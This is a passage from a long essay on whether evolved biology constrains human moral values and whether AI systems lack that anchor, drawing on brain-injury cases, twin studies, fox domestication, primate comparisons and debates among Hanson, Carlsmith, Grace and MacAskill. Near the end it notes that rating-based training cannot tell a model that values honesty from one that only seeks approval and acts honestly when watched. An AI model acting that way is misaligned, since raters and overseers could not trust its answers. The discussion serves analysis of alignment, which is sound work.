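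Prefrontal damage seems to affect moral values more when it happens in early childhood than in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two young adults who had suffered such damage before the age of 16 months, one when a vehicle ran her over and the other through surgery for a tumour. Both grew up in stable homes with well-adjusted siblings, yet they stole, lied, attacked people and showed little remorse. When they reasoned about moral dilemmas, they thought mainly about avoiding punishment, unlike patients injured as adults.

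Two cases are too few to generalise from, but Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) found a similar contrast in a larger group. People injured in childhood were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for personal gain, while people injured as adults rejected such acts as firmly as other people did. The researchers also found the childhood pattern in psychopaths, which is further reason to doubt that psychopaths' moral judgement is entirely normal.

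People seem to need this region to acquire concern for others beyond self-interest, but they can keep much of what they have learned if they lose the region later. The evidence comes from very few patients, and their injuries often extended beyond the region. Still, the childhood cases show that a child with brain damage may not develop ordinary moral concern, even in a good home and a normal society.

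### Williams syndrome

People with Williams syndrome are missing about 26 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. The condition affects roughly one person in 10,000 and usually causes heart problems and mild to moderate intellectual disability. It also makes many of them unusually friendly, and children with the syndrome often approach strangers as if they were old friends.

People with Williams syndrome also seem to respond strongly to other people's distress. In an experiment by Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan (2000), an adult pretended to have hurt her knee. Children with Williams syndrome showed more concern than children with Prader-Willi syndrome, another genetic condition that affects learning.

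Andreia Santos and colleagues (2010) told short stories to 20 children with Williams syndrome and 20 typically developing children, and asked which of two pictured people each story was about. The typically developing children tended to match good characters with light-skinned people and bad ones with dark-skinned people. The children with Williams syndrome showed no clear racial preference, but both groups showed gender stereotypes. The researchers suggested that social fear, which is unusually weak in people with Williams syndrome, contributes to racial bias but not to gender stereotypes.

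That small study measured what children associate with skin colour, not how they treat people. But Williams syndrome may be the best example of a genetic difference affecting something like moral scope, since it weakens the usual boundary between familiar people and strangers. These children kept many of the social conventions they had learned. They can still be lonely despite their friendliness, and many have trouble keeping friends or recognising people who mean them harm.

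### What heritability measures

These are unusual cases, whereas twin studies can estimate how much genes contribute to ordinary differences in values. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar environments, a simple estimate of heritability is

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

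where r₁ is the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If identical twins' answers to a question correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.30, heritability is 0.40. In other words, genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in that population.

| Trait | Estimated heritability |
|---|---|
| Giving money away in an experiment | about 0.20 |
| Views on 28 political and social issues (average) | 0.32 |
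| Refusing low offers in the ultimatum game | over 0.40 |
| Concern for care and fairness | 0.49 |
| Concern for loyalty, authority and purity | 0.66 |
| Callous and unemotional traits in childhood | 0.77 |

The first and third estimates come from research on Swedish twins by David Cesarini, Björn Wallace and colleagues, and the second from research on American twins by John Alford and colleagues (2005). Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates (2023) produced the two estimates for moral foundations. But Kevin Smith and colleagues (2017) found little evidence that moral foundations were heritable, and their participants' answers changed considerably over time.

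*Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) uses mothers' ratings of lack of guilt and empathy in 8,958 pairs of twins at ages 7, 9, 12 and 16. Genetic differences accounted for 76.5% of the variation in the children's initial level of these traits and 43.6% in how that level changed.

Researchers have had much less success in finding the genes for callousness, and there is no short list of known ones. *Genetics of Callous-Unemotional Behavior in Children* (Viding, Price et al., 2013) tested whether unrelated children with more similar DNA were also more alike in callousness. This method detects only the combined effects of common genetic variants, and it gave a heritability close to zero. Callousness may depend on rare variants or combinations of genes that this method misses, or twin studies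 may overestimate the influence of genes.

Heritability is also of very little use for explaining a trait that everyone shares. Twin studies can help explain why some people care more than others, but not why people care at all. Genes build human hands, but the heritability of the number of hands is close to zero because nearly everyone is born with two, and most people who have fewer lost one in an accident. Similarly, if all parents loved their children equally, twin studies would find no heritable variation in parental love, even if it were entirely innate.

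A highly heritable trait can still change quickly when conditions change. *How much variation in human behavior is due to variation in our genes?* (2021) gives the example of height in Japan, where the average rose by three to four inches in about 30 years. Acceptance of homosexuality could likewise rise across a whole country while genetic differences continued to influence who accepted it first.

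### Can genes specify a value?

Heritability became central to a dispute over shard theory, an account of human values that AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, they hold that a value is an influence on decisions that forms through rewarding experiences and becomes active in certain situations. For instance, when a person tells a joke and a friend smiles, the smile activates the person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. After many such experiences, the person values friendship.

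Turner (2022) argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that most values must form in a similar way. A child has to learn the concept of death, and different children's brains will probably store it in different neurons. The genome is fixed before any of this learning, so it cannot contain instructions to connect those particular neurons to fear. By the same reasoning, genes can't directly wire a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family or cheating on a partner.

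However, genes can use signals whose location is predictable. Turner's example is a simple detector for cute faces, connected to the nerve cells that carry information from the eyes. If seeing a baby's face is rewarding, people may learn to value babies even though no gene specifies the concept of a baby.

Turner points out that people born blind organise their brains differently yet still care about others. This counts against the idea that the concept of a person could end up in much the same place in everyone because all brains develop similarly. Some readers of the essay thought genes could get around the problem with a crude innate detector, which would identify roughly the right thing early in life until a more accurate learned concept replaced it. Similarly, a newly hatched duckling follows the first large moving object it sees and then learns to recognise its mother.

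The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks the argument misunderstands evolution. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he points out that genes don't need to inspect a finished brain, because genetic variants produce slightly different brains and the variants that work better spread. If genes could build only what they could locate in advance, he argues, they could not build a spine or a retina either.

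Miller also objects that shard theory treats the mind as close to a blank slate. He cites a review of 17,804 traits from twin studies that found an average heritability of 0.49, and a review of animal behaviour that found an average of 0.24. He adds that heritability often rises with age. In one study, children's helpfulness became more heritable between the ages of two and seven. He would expect genetic influence to fade with age if genes supplied only a few simple rewards and experience shaped the rest.

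In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, Pope replied that his rough guess for the heritability of any given trait, including values, was also about 50%. He said shard theory is about how genes influence values, not how much. The neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes added that we should expect heritability to rise with age if people inherit different rewards, because it takes time to find the ideas and ways of life that suit one's temperament, and a sheltered child may not encounter them until adulthood.

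Pope and Byrnes have the stronger argument in this exchange, because heritability doesn't show how genes affect a trait. In the study by Alford and colleagues, views on school prayer had a heritability of about 0.41, although schools are far too recent for humans to have evolved specific views about them. Genes must influence such views indirectly, perhaps through differences in temperament. But Miller is right that indirect influence can still be reliable. Tooby and Cosmides have long argued that traits can develop reliably through genes interacting with regular features of the environment, such as gravity or the presence of a mother.

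The evidence on kin recognition fits both views. Children who identify siblings by years of living together can do so without an innate concept of genetic relatedness, but only if they grow up with their siblings. If many values depend on cues like this, a change in the environment could alter them as much as a change in the genes.

*Shard Theory*, a later comparison of the theory with research in psychology, concludes that the theory fits conditioning well but neglects how a person's existing beliefs and thoughts influence what they learn. For example, someone can come to oppose slavery by reading a pamphlet, without any reward like a friend's smile.

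### Ten generations of foxes

Selective breeding can change inherited drives quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in Siberia, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment for decades, described it in 1999. The researchers tested how each fox reacted to a person who tried to feed and touch it. They usually let at most 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed.

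The sixth generation included foxes that whimpered for attention and licked people as dogs do. Such foxes made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. The researchers limited the pups' contact with people so that training could not explain the change.

The breeder's equation gives an idea of why it happened so fast:

R = h²S

R is the change in the average from one generation to the next, and S is how far the chosen parents are above the average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the top 20% of females about 1.40, so S is the midpoint, 1.73. Trut put the heritability of tameness at about 0.35. The average should rise by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation (0.35 × 1.73), or about six standard deviations over ten generations if heritability stays the same. By then, the average fox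 would be tamer than almost any of the founders.

However, Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the founders were already farm animals, descended from foxes on Canadian farms that had been breeding them since the nineteenth century. The change also depended on more than one gene. Anna Kukekova and colleagues (2018) found 103 regions of the genome that differed between tame, aggressive and ordinary farm foxes. Selection can evidently change a drive greatly in a few generations, even when many genes influence it.

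### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos show what natural selection can do with more time. Their ancestors separated between one and two million years ago, and they share about 99.6% of their DNA. Michael Wilson and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee communities, observed for a total of 426 years, and four bonobo communities, observed for 92. They counted 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees and one suspected killing by bonobos. At the chimpanzee rate, the bonobo records would include about 33 killings (152/426 × 92 ≈ 33).

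Most of the chimpanzees' victims belonged to other communities. Bonobos from different groups often travel together, and Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck (2023) observed them grooming and sharing food with members of other groups. In a sanctuary experiment by Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare (2013), bonobos were willing to share food with a stranger, and some preferred a stranger to a member of their own group.

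Maud Mouginot and colleagues (2024) found that male bonobos were aggressive towards other males nearly three times as often as male chimpanzees were. The two species seem to differ mainly in how severe their violence is and how they treat outsiders.

Some of the difference between chimpanzees and bonobos in tolerance of outsiders may be learned, or may result from bonobos living where food is easier to find, so genes need not explain all of it. Neither species has moral rules in the human sense. But if such close relatives can differ so much in tolerance, an intelligent ape need not have a morality as narrow in scope as many human ones.

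### How few are the parts?

Experiments on voles show that changing a single gene can strengthen a drive, but such results can be misleading because the drive may survive the loss of a related gene. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles generally do not. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the gene for one hormone receptor to a small part of male meadow voles' brains, and the males came to prefer their partners to strangers. Biologists had thought that prairie voles needed the receptor for oxytocin, a related hormone, to form pairs. But in 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues bred prairie voles without that receptor, and these voles still formed pairs.

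The human evidence is also mixed. Damage to one brain region in infancy can prevent much of normal moral development, and losing about 26 genes can weaken the fear of strangers. But callousness and political attitudes seem to depend on many genes, each with a small effect. That makes them hard to change by editing a single gene, but as the foxes show, it does little to stop strong selection from changing them.

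Empathy, fear and aggression, which help anchor human values, look easy to change, whether or not only a few genes are involved. They affect how much people care about a value and whom they care about. Knowledge of moral rules seems harder to change, presumably because people learn it from many sources and can remember it without feeling much. But psychopaths show that this knowledge may do little to restrain someone who lacks empathy and fear.

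None of these changes produced a morality like that of Darwin's bees. Psychopaths and people with brain damage may care less about killing a brother, but they don't come to see it as a duty. Small changes to brains or genes seem to weaken, strengthen or redirect concerns that people already have. A conscience like the one Darwin imagined would probably require different social instincts, and bees had tens of millions of years to evolve theirs.

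## Do the limits seen so far apply to our descendants?

No known society has had a morality like that of Darwin's bees. The argument about the future is that our descendants are therefore unlikely to value what no known society has valued. But the record of past societies may be missing some exceptions, and even a complete record would cover only the conditions in which people have lived so far.

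### How much can a sample rule out?

The earlier calculation for respect for property works for any value. If a share p of all societies condemn it, the chance that none of n independent societies does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The bound is about 6% for helping kin, based on evidence from 47 societies, compared with 28% for fairness. When n is large, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% would take about 300 independent societies, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000. If the 47 societies were as closely related as those in the earlier example of Galton's problem, the bound for helping kin would rise to about 17%.

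Linguists have the same difficulty, although they have thousands of languages to study. Piantadosi and Gibson (2013), in *Quantitative Standards for Absolute Linguistic Universals*, calculated how many independent languages researchers would need to show that a rule of grammar has no exceptions, and concluded that they generally cannot get that many. A later study, *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, tested 191 proposed universals on a much larger sample of languages, corrected for shared ancestry and contact between neighbours, and found support for about a third. Proposed moral universals may hold up better or worse than grammatical ones, but a pattern that looks universal in a small sample can fail in a larger one.

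The argument about the future requires only that most of our descendants have values fairly close to ours, so a few exceptions don't refute it. If 94% of past societies approved of helping kin, and future societies are like past ones, most future societies will approve of it too. However, a long future could contain many societies. If each of 500 independent societies had a 1% chance of abandoning a value, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). That would matter little if the society stayed small, but a great deal if it outgrew or conquered the others.

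### What every past society had in common

These calculations assume that future societies come from the same population as past ones. Someone who boiled water in every coastal village would measure about 100 °C each time and grow more confident with each test, but her result would not hold in La Paz, where water boils at about 88 °C because the city is 3,600 metres above sea level.

Every recorded society has lived with scarcity and death. All of their members began life as helpless children, and nearly all needed other people's work. Many shared values seem to depend on these conditions. Property rules, for example, settle disputes over things that two people cannot both have. A child raised alone by machines would get neither of the cues that help children recognise their siblings.

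Mutual dependence supports reciprocity. In the earlier example, the giver lost 1 point by helping and the recipient gained 3. If a machine offers the same help for 0.5 points, a neighbour's help saves the recipient only 0.5, so neighbours who trade help lose more than they gain, however often they meet. They might still feel grateful to each other, but they would have lost one of the main reasons for teaching gratitude to their children.

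In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect advanced AI to change several of these conditions. Human labour would lose its economic value, and the people making decisions for society could be millions or billions of times richer than people today. They suggest that liberal and egalitarian views may have spread because societies that held them did better in an industrial economy. If so, the trend need not continue once that economy is gone. Morris's theory that each age gets the values it needs implies the same.

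The effects of ending ageing would be harder to predict. Societies change their values partly because the old die and the young take their places, so people who lived for thousands of years might keep values stable for longer than any tradition has, and might hold power for as long.

Rich countries offer a partial test, because conditions there have already moved some way from those of the past. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, whereas in the richest countries fewer than one in a hundred now do. Parents there don't seem to love their children less, and in recent decades people in many countries became somewhat more likely to say that parents should make sacrifices for their children. This is good evidence that care for children doesn't depend on the danger of losing them. But nobody has observed a society without childhood, or one whose members didn't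 need each other.

### Hanson's case for plasticity

The economist Robin Hanson thinks human values have no obvious limits even without such changes. He made part of his case in a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of AI. They argue that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, evolution gave people a desire for sex and a taste for energy-rich food, but they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener that provides no energy.

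Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, objects that this argument also applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including biological ones. By the same reasoning, if we can't predict what such beings will want, and they are more powerful than those who stay the same, we should fear them as much as we fear AI. He considers the reply that AI values will change faster, but thinks culture can change human values quickly too. Others had told him that human desires are much less pliable than those of AI systems, but he sees a much smaller difference because culture makes people "quite pliable".

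Contraception supports him in one respect, since it changed how people live but left their sex drive as it was. Falk Lieder, a reader of the essay, argued that we could have foreseen such changes, because evolved drives rely on simple detectors, such as one for sweetness, and anything new that sets off a detector will attract people. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess or monasticism this way. Monasticism is a particularly good example, because monks give up sex, children and property, all of which we would expect evolution to have made attractive. But monasteries have always had to recruit from families who gave up none of these things, so no whole society has lived like this for long.

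Hanson also relies on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's research on cultural evolution. In *How Plastic Are Values?* (2015), a review of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, he quotes a passage about chili peppers. The plants evolved a chemical that deters mammals from eating the fruit by activating a pain channel, yet about a quarter of all adults now eat chilies regularly. If culture can teach people to enjoy pain, it can presumably teach them to enjoy many other things. But people who love chilies still feel the burn, through the same pain channel as everyone else. They have learned a new attitude to that signal, and they don't come to enjoy being scalded. The example shows that culture can greatly change how people respond to an evolved drive without removing the drive.

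Speed matters to Hanson because he expects values to change along with the economy. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz reports Hanson's estimate that 20,000 years ago the economy doubled every 250,000 years, a few centuries ago every 1,000 years, and now roughly every 15 years. Hanson thinks people could adapt even if it doubled every year. If ten doublings always changed values by the same amount, that change would take 150 years at the present rate and ten years at the faster one. At the faster rate, few children would grow up to share their parents' outlook. Surveys give some reason to doubt that equal growth always brings equal change in values, since recent growth has come with large changes in attitudes to sex but much smaller ones in attitudes to parents and children.

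Hanson concludes that most fear of AI may be fear of future change in general. He thinks most people would be repelled at first if they could see the world a billion years from now, whoever was living in it. He may be right about what frightens people, but a general fear of change can still be justified in some cases.

### Is there a core that doesn't change?

Hanson discussed these ideas with the AI researcher Katja Grace in a recorded conversation, which Lantz retells as a dialogue. Lantz warns that he edited, compressed and paraphrased the conversation, so his version is a guide to their positions, not their exact words.

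In Hanson's account, Grace asks whether human values have changed that much. She suggests that instrumental values, which people hold because they lead to something else, change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness stay much the same. She thinks AI could have any values but humans couldn't, possibly because they are particular biological creatures. Hanson answers that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be.

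The claim about the ancients depends on what "happiness" means. Aristotle thought everyone agreed that *eudaimonia* was the highest good. Translators often call this happiness, but he meant living and acting well more than feeling pleased. Locke thought the desire for happiness was one of the few things everyone is born with.

Hanson's better objection is that nobody knows where the core begins. He asks Grace to imagine someone who likes a particular song. That person might not mind if people forget the song as long as they still like hip hop, or if they forget hip hop as long as they still like music. The person might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and allowed for skill and expression. Hanson can't find a principle for deciding where to stop. People also don't know which of their goals serve the others, such as whether they want money in order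 to be liked or the reverse.

The broad definition of courage raised the same difficulty. If Grace makes the core abstract enough, it will survive almost any change, but we will learn very little from it about how our descendants will live. To avoid this, she would have to say in advance what would count as losing the core.

She does offer one fairly definite candidate. She would see no value in a world where nothing happened except that a number in a ledger grew, with nobody there to enjoy anything. Descendants with ordinary human brains will presumably still find some experiences pleasant and others painful, so biology does seem to set a limit here. That limit applies to what people can enjoy or suffer, but people who all want to be happy may still disagree about whose happiness counts, as Roman slaveholders and their slaves surely did.

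A reader's comment on Grace's post about the conversation, *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, gives a reason to expect more than this. The reader argues that raising children usually works because the brain's structure and growth constrain what they learn. The cases of childhood brain injury described earlier support this, since those children failed to develop ordinary moral concern even in good homes. But while these constraints make children easy to teach, they don't determine what adults will teach them.

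In another conversation that Lantz retells, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that most people from the past would come to approve of most of our values if they thought about them carefully. He also says he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. Hanson lists changes he thinks people from the past would reject, such as neglecting their gods, their family lines and their elders. He adds that arguments seldom change values, and that the world changes and people go along with it.

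The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up this dispute in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024). He suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks would be. He also points out a tension in Hanson's position. We may be glad that the Greeks didn't force their values on us, but anyone is glad to have the values they have, and beings who loved suffering would be equally glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. Carlsmith thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they had more information, heard the arguments and had time to think. If they would still be horrified, their example gives us a reason to try to influence our descendants' values, which is the opposite of what Hanson recommends.

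### When small differences become large

Even if all our descendants kept a core of human values, the differences between them might grow. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In extremal Goodhart, a form of this law, two goals that agree in ordinary cases diverge when someone pursues one of them to an extreme.

Suppose a hedonist cares only about how pleasant life is and a perfectionist cares only about what people achieve. Each unit of money they spend on health is worth 3 points to both, but only the first ten units do any good. After that, a unit buys either 1 point of pleasure or 1 point of achievement. With a budget of ten, both would spend everything on health, and an observer would think they had the same values. With a budget of 1,000, the hedonist would spend the other 990 on pleasure, for a total of 1,020 points. The perfectionist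 would count only 30 of these, or 3% of what she could have had by spending the money her own way. With a budget of a million, that share would fall to 0.003%.

She gets 30 points every time, so by that measure the hedonist's wealth doesn't harm her. She is worse off only compared with what the money could have bought. Whether the two have "close" values therefore depends partly on how much power they have and which comparison we make.

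*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) applies extremal Goodhart to differences between humans. Yudkowsky had argued that value is fragile, so that a future guided by nearly the right values could still be worthless. If those values left out boredom, the future might be a single excellent experience repeated forever, and if they left out contact with reality, everyone might end up in machines that simulate a good life. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would accept such worlds. He asks why Yudkowsky's argument should apply to AI systems with slightly different values but not to humans who differ slightly in theirs. People share bodies, genes, ways of thinking and much of their upbringing, but he thinks nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to exempt them from the argument.

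His clearest example is a pair of moral theories. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. If H is happiness and S is suffering, classical utilitarians score a world as H − S and negative utilitarians score it as −S. Both would value curing a disease at 100 if the cure removed 100 points of suffering. But suppose they could fill a galaxy with mostly happy people, creating 1,000,000 points of happiness and 1,000 of suffering. Classical utilitarians would score that galaxy at 999,000, and negative utilitarians would score it at −1,000. An empty galaxy scores 0 on both theories, so negative utilitarians would prefer to leave it empty. Yet the people who hold these theories have the same evolved architecture, and Carlsmith adds that they often think alike and read the same blogs.

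A shared mental architecture can cause conflict as well as agreement. If Bob wants the best for Bob and Sally wants the best for Sally, the same self-interested drive gives them incompatible aims.

But few people hold either utilitarian theory in pure form, and both reduce everything to a single score. In Schwartz's surveys, people rated many values as important, and someone who cares about kindness, freedom and safety has less reason to push any one of them to an extreme. Carlsmith also reports Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples each remove one value completely. She compares this to calling faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. Real faces differ in many small ways and still look like faces, and most differences between people's values may be similarly small.

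An imperfect match between two people's values isn't enough to produce the effect either. Suppose they score 1,000 possible futures, their scores follow bell curves, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.9. The first person's favourite will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on her own scale and, on average, about 2.9 on the other person's, so both would be very happy with it. If they chose from a million futures and the correlation stayed the same, the second figure would still average 90% of the first. Extremal Goodhart happens only if the correlation itself breaks down among extreme options, and Carlsmith accepts that one would have to say much more about when and why it does.

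He also doesn't believe most people would create worthless worlds. He expects a great many to do far better than an AI that cared only about making paperclips, Yudkowsky's standard example of an alien goal. He is asking what would happen if one person became all-powerful, turned their values into a consistent formula and rearranged the universe to fit it. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* stresses that this is different from saying people make each other worse off in ordinary life. One reader replied to Carlsmith that if living alongside people with different values were bad for us, population growth would be too, and doubted that anyone would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion.

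Carlsmith concludes that people get along today partly because nobody has that much power. If so, we can learn from past societies how humans with similar amounts of power have treated one another, but much less about what any of them would do without that restraint.

### Would reflection bring people together?

Perhaps people would agree on moral questions if they had enough time to think. Much moral disagreement comes from false beliefs or poor reasoning, and very capable AI advisers could correct both. If everyone ended up with nearly the same values, small initial differences would not matter. Carlsmith calls such convergence a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

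MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to doubt that these limits will apply to our descendants. People with different values agree today about goods such as health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have as much of these goods as they can use, they will turn to what they want for its own sake, where they agree less. Some of today's agreement also results from pressure. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the Mormon church's president announced a revelation and the church gave up the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of it.

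People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose paths differ by five degrees are less than a metre apart after ten metres but about 14 kilometres apart after 100 miles.

This comparison assumes flat ground. In a valley, walkers who set out in different directions may all end up by the river, and evolved architecture could similarly lead people with different values towards the same ones. Opinion on moral issues has tended to move in the same direction in many different societies, which is some evidence for this. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a single wave of influence could have caused the shift, and that there might have been a different wave if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

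They add that if moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, as moral realists believe, careful thinkers might discover the same ones, but these could seem so strange that few people would want to act on them. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points and ways of reflecting have no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Carlsmith likewise imagines classical utilitarians splitting into factions, each devoted to its own version of perfect pleasure.

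Many people may not care what they would think after a million years of reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner, who might suspect that endless reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers, but buy the present anyway.

These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would agree about the best possible future, but MacAskill and Moorhouse set a very high standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have. Our descendants could fall far short of that and still agree that torture is bad and that children should be cared for. The argument about the future requires only that their values stay closer to ours than the values of AI systems would.

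### Wants that run out, and bargains

Differences in values would also matter less if people's wants saturate, meaning that they want only so much of something. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that each extra dollar usually does less for a rich person's own comfort, while the good it can do for others falls more slowly. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

ln x + y / 1,000,000

where x is what she spends on herself and y is what she gives away. An extra dollar for herself adds 1/x, and an extra dollar for others adds one millionth. She will therefore spend her first million on herself and give away the rest. If she has a billion dollars, she will give away 99.9% of it, although she cares very little about other people.

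Billionaires don't yet behave like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth but give away about $50 billion, or 6%. A person's most lasting desire also may not be generous. Someone might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or more shrines to himself. If ordinary wants are easily satisfied, most of the universe's resources will go to whatever people want without limit, and people may differ most in those wants.

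People who still disagree could bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar kind of society, while a minority want as much happiness as the universe can hold. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took the other galaxies, both groups could get nearly everything they wanted. Even the classical and negative utilitarians might find a compromise. If they could fill their galaxy with people who never suffered by giving up a little happiness, it might contain 900,000 points of happiness. Classical utilitarians would get 90% of their previous score, and negative utilitarians would like it as much as an empty galaxy.

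Such bargains aren't always easier between groups with more similar values. Two groups that both want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer a group that cares mainly about nature. Bargaining also requires each side to have some power, and it gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care pay him. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future.

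The possibility of convergence and compromise has still made MacAskill more hopeful. He estimated in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%.

### If the architecture changes

Premise 3 is that our descendants will keep the evolved architecture. If nobody interferes, natural selection is unlikely to change it much within a few centuries. Suppose one person in a million has an inherited tendency to want as many children as possible, and people with this tendency have 10% more surviving children than others each generation. The tendency would take about 145 generations, or 4,000 years, to spread to half the population.

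People today have many separate desires that usually led their ancestors to have children. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will simply know that they value having more descendants. He thinks this single abstract goal would guide them better than separate desires through varied and changing environments.

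Selection can also work through culture, which can be much faster. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to more than 400,000 today, doubling roughly every 20 years. But they have large families because of their faith and way of life, and show no sign of valuing descendants above everything else. Selection favours whatever leads people to have more children, and a religion may do this better than an abstract goal. Hanson accepts that populations could settle into a state in which having the most descendants also served other values, but he doubts it would last.

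He thinks the only way to avoid the outcome he predicts is to stop evolution or slow it to a crawl. That would require a powerful government over the whole civilisation, and he thinks the civilisation would then risk slowly decaying. He prefers to accept descendants with very different values.

People may change themselves and their children deliberately rather than wait for selection. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some will choose to stay basically human, while others will enhance their bodies and minds or copy their minds into computers and then modify themselves. A grandchild with edited genes is still a descendant by reproduction, though a mind copied into a computer hardly is. Selective breeding alone made Belyaev's foxes tame within ten generations. Direct gene editing could in principle be faster, though it would be hard to do for traits that depend on thousands of genes.

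Parents who could choose their children's temperaments would presumably start from present values, and most would probably want kind children. But when those children became parents, they would choose by their own values, and small changes could add up. Suppose each generation shifts some trait, such as concern for strangers, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the direction is random each time, the typical total shift after 100 generations is one standard deviation (0.1 × √100), which is well within the present range. If every generation shifts the trait the same way, perhaps because parents are competing to have successful children, the total is ten standard deviations, and hardly anyone alive today would be like the average person of that time.

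People could also use the same technology to preserve the architecture, if they wanted to and could stop others from abandoning it. Shared biology therefore constrains our descendants' values only as long as they keep it, and some may have reasons to give it up.

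## Does AI lack what anchors human values?

Premise 4, that AI systems lack our evolved architecture, matters only if training can't supply what that architecture provides. Language models learn from an enormous record of what people have praised, condemned and regretted, so they might pick up values close to ours without the biology.

### Drives first or words first

A baby wants food, warmth and company long before it understands anything about right and wrong. It then spends more than a decade depending on people who can reward it, punish it or withdraw their affection. By the time a child can follow a moral argument, she already cares about some of the people it concerns. The cases of early brain damage suggest that teaching achieves much less when a child lacks some of these motives.

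A language model learns in nearly the opposite order. In the first stage, pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, which include defences of slavery as well as abolitionist pamphlets. This teaches it what a slaveholder would probably say and also what a Quaker would. Developers then narrow the repertoire. They ask people to choose the better of two answers, and fit a score r to each answer so that

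P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers also write principles and have a model judge answers by them. Finally, developers train models on tasks such as repairing a program, and reward them if the program passes an automatic test.

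Training on human ratings rewards whatever the raters approve of. A model that valued honesty and one that valued approval would give the same answers whenever raters could spot a lie, so raters can't tell them apart. Parents have a similar difficulty with a child who shares her toys while they are watching. But parents can count on most children inheriting some concern for others, and nobody knows whether pre-training gives a model anything equivalent.

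### A dot among possible minds

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that "What will AIs do?" is a trick question. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture, but "AI" could refer to almost any mind that people might build. He pictured humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds. Two AI designs, he wrote, might be less alike than a person and a petunia, which at least use the same molecular machine to supply their cells with energy. Even if we count only minds that a trillion bits could specify, there are about 2 to the power of a trillion of them, so any claim about what all minds do has that many chances to be false.

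One reader objected to the petunia example, arguing that shared parts are weak evidence of shared character. Every English text contains the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian play.

A bigger problem is that we can infer very little from the number of possible minds about which ones people will build. Nearly every possible string of a million letters is gibberish, but novels aren't, because novelists don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose minds at random either, since they start from human text and discard systems that customers find useless or frightening. Yudkowsky's argument does refute the idea that any sufficiently intelligent mind would come to share our values. If AI systems do share our values, it must be because of something particular about how people made them.

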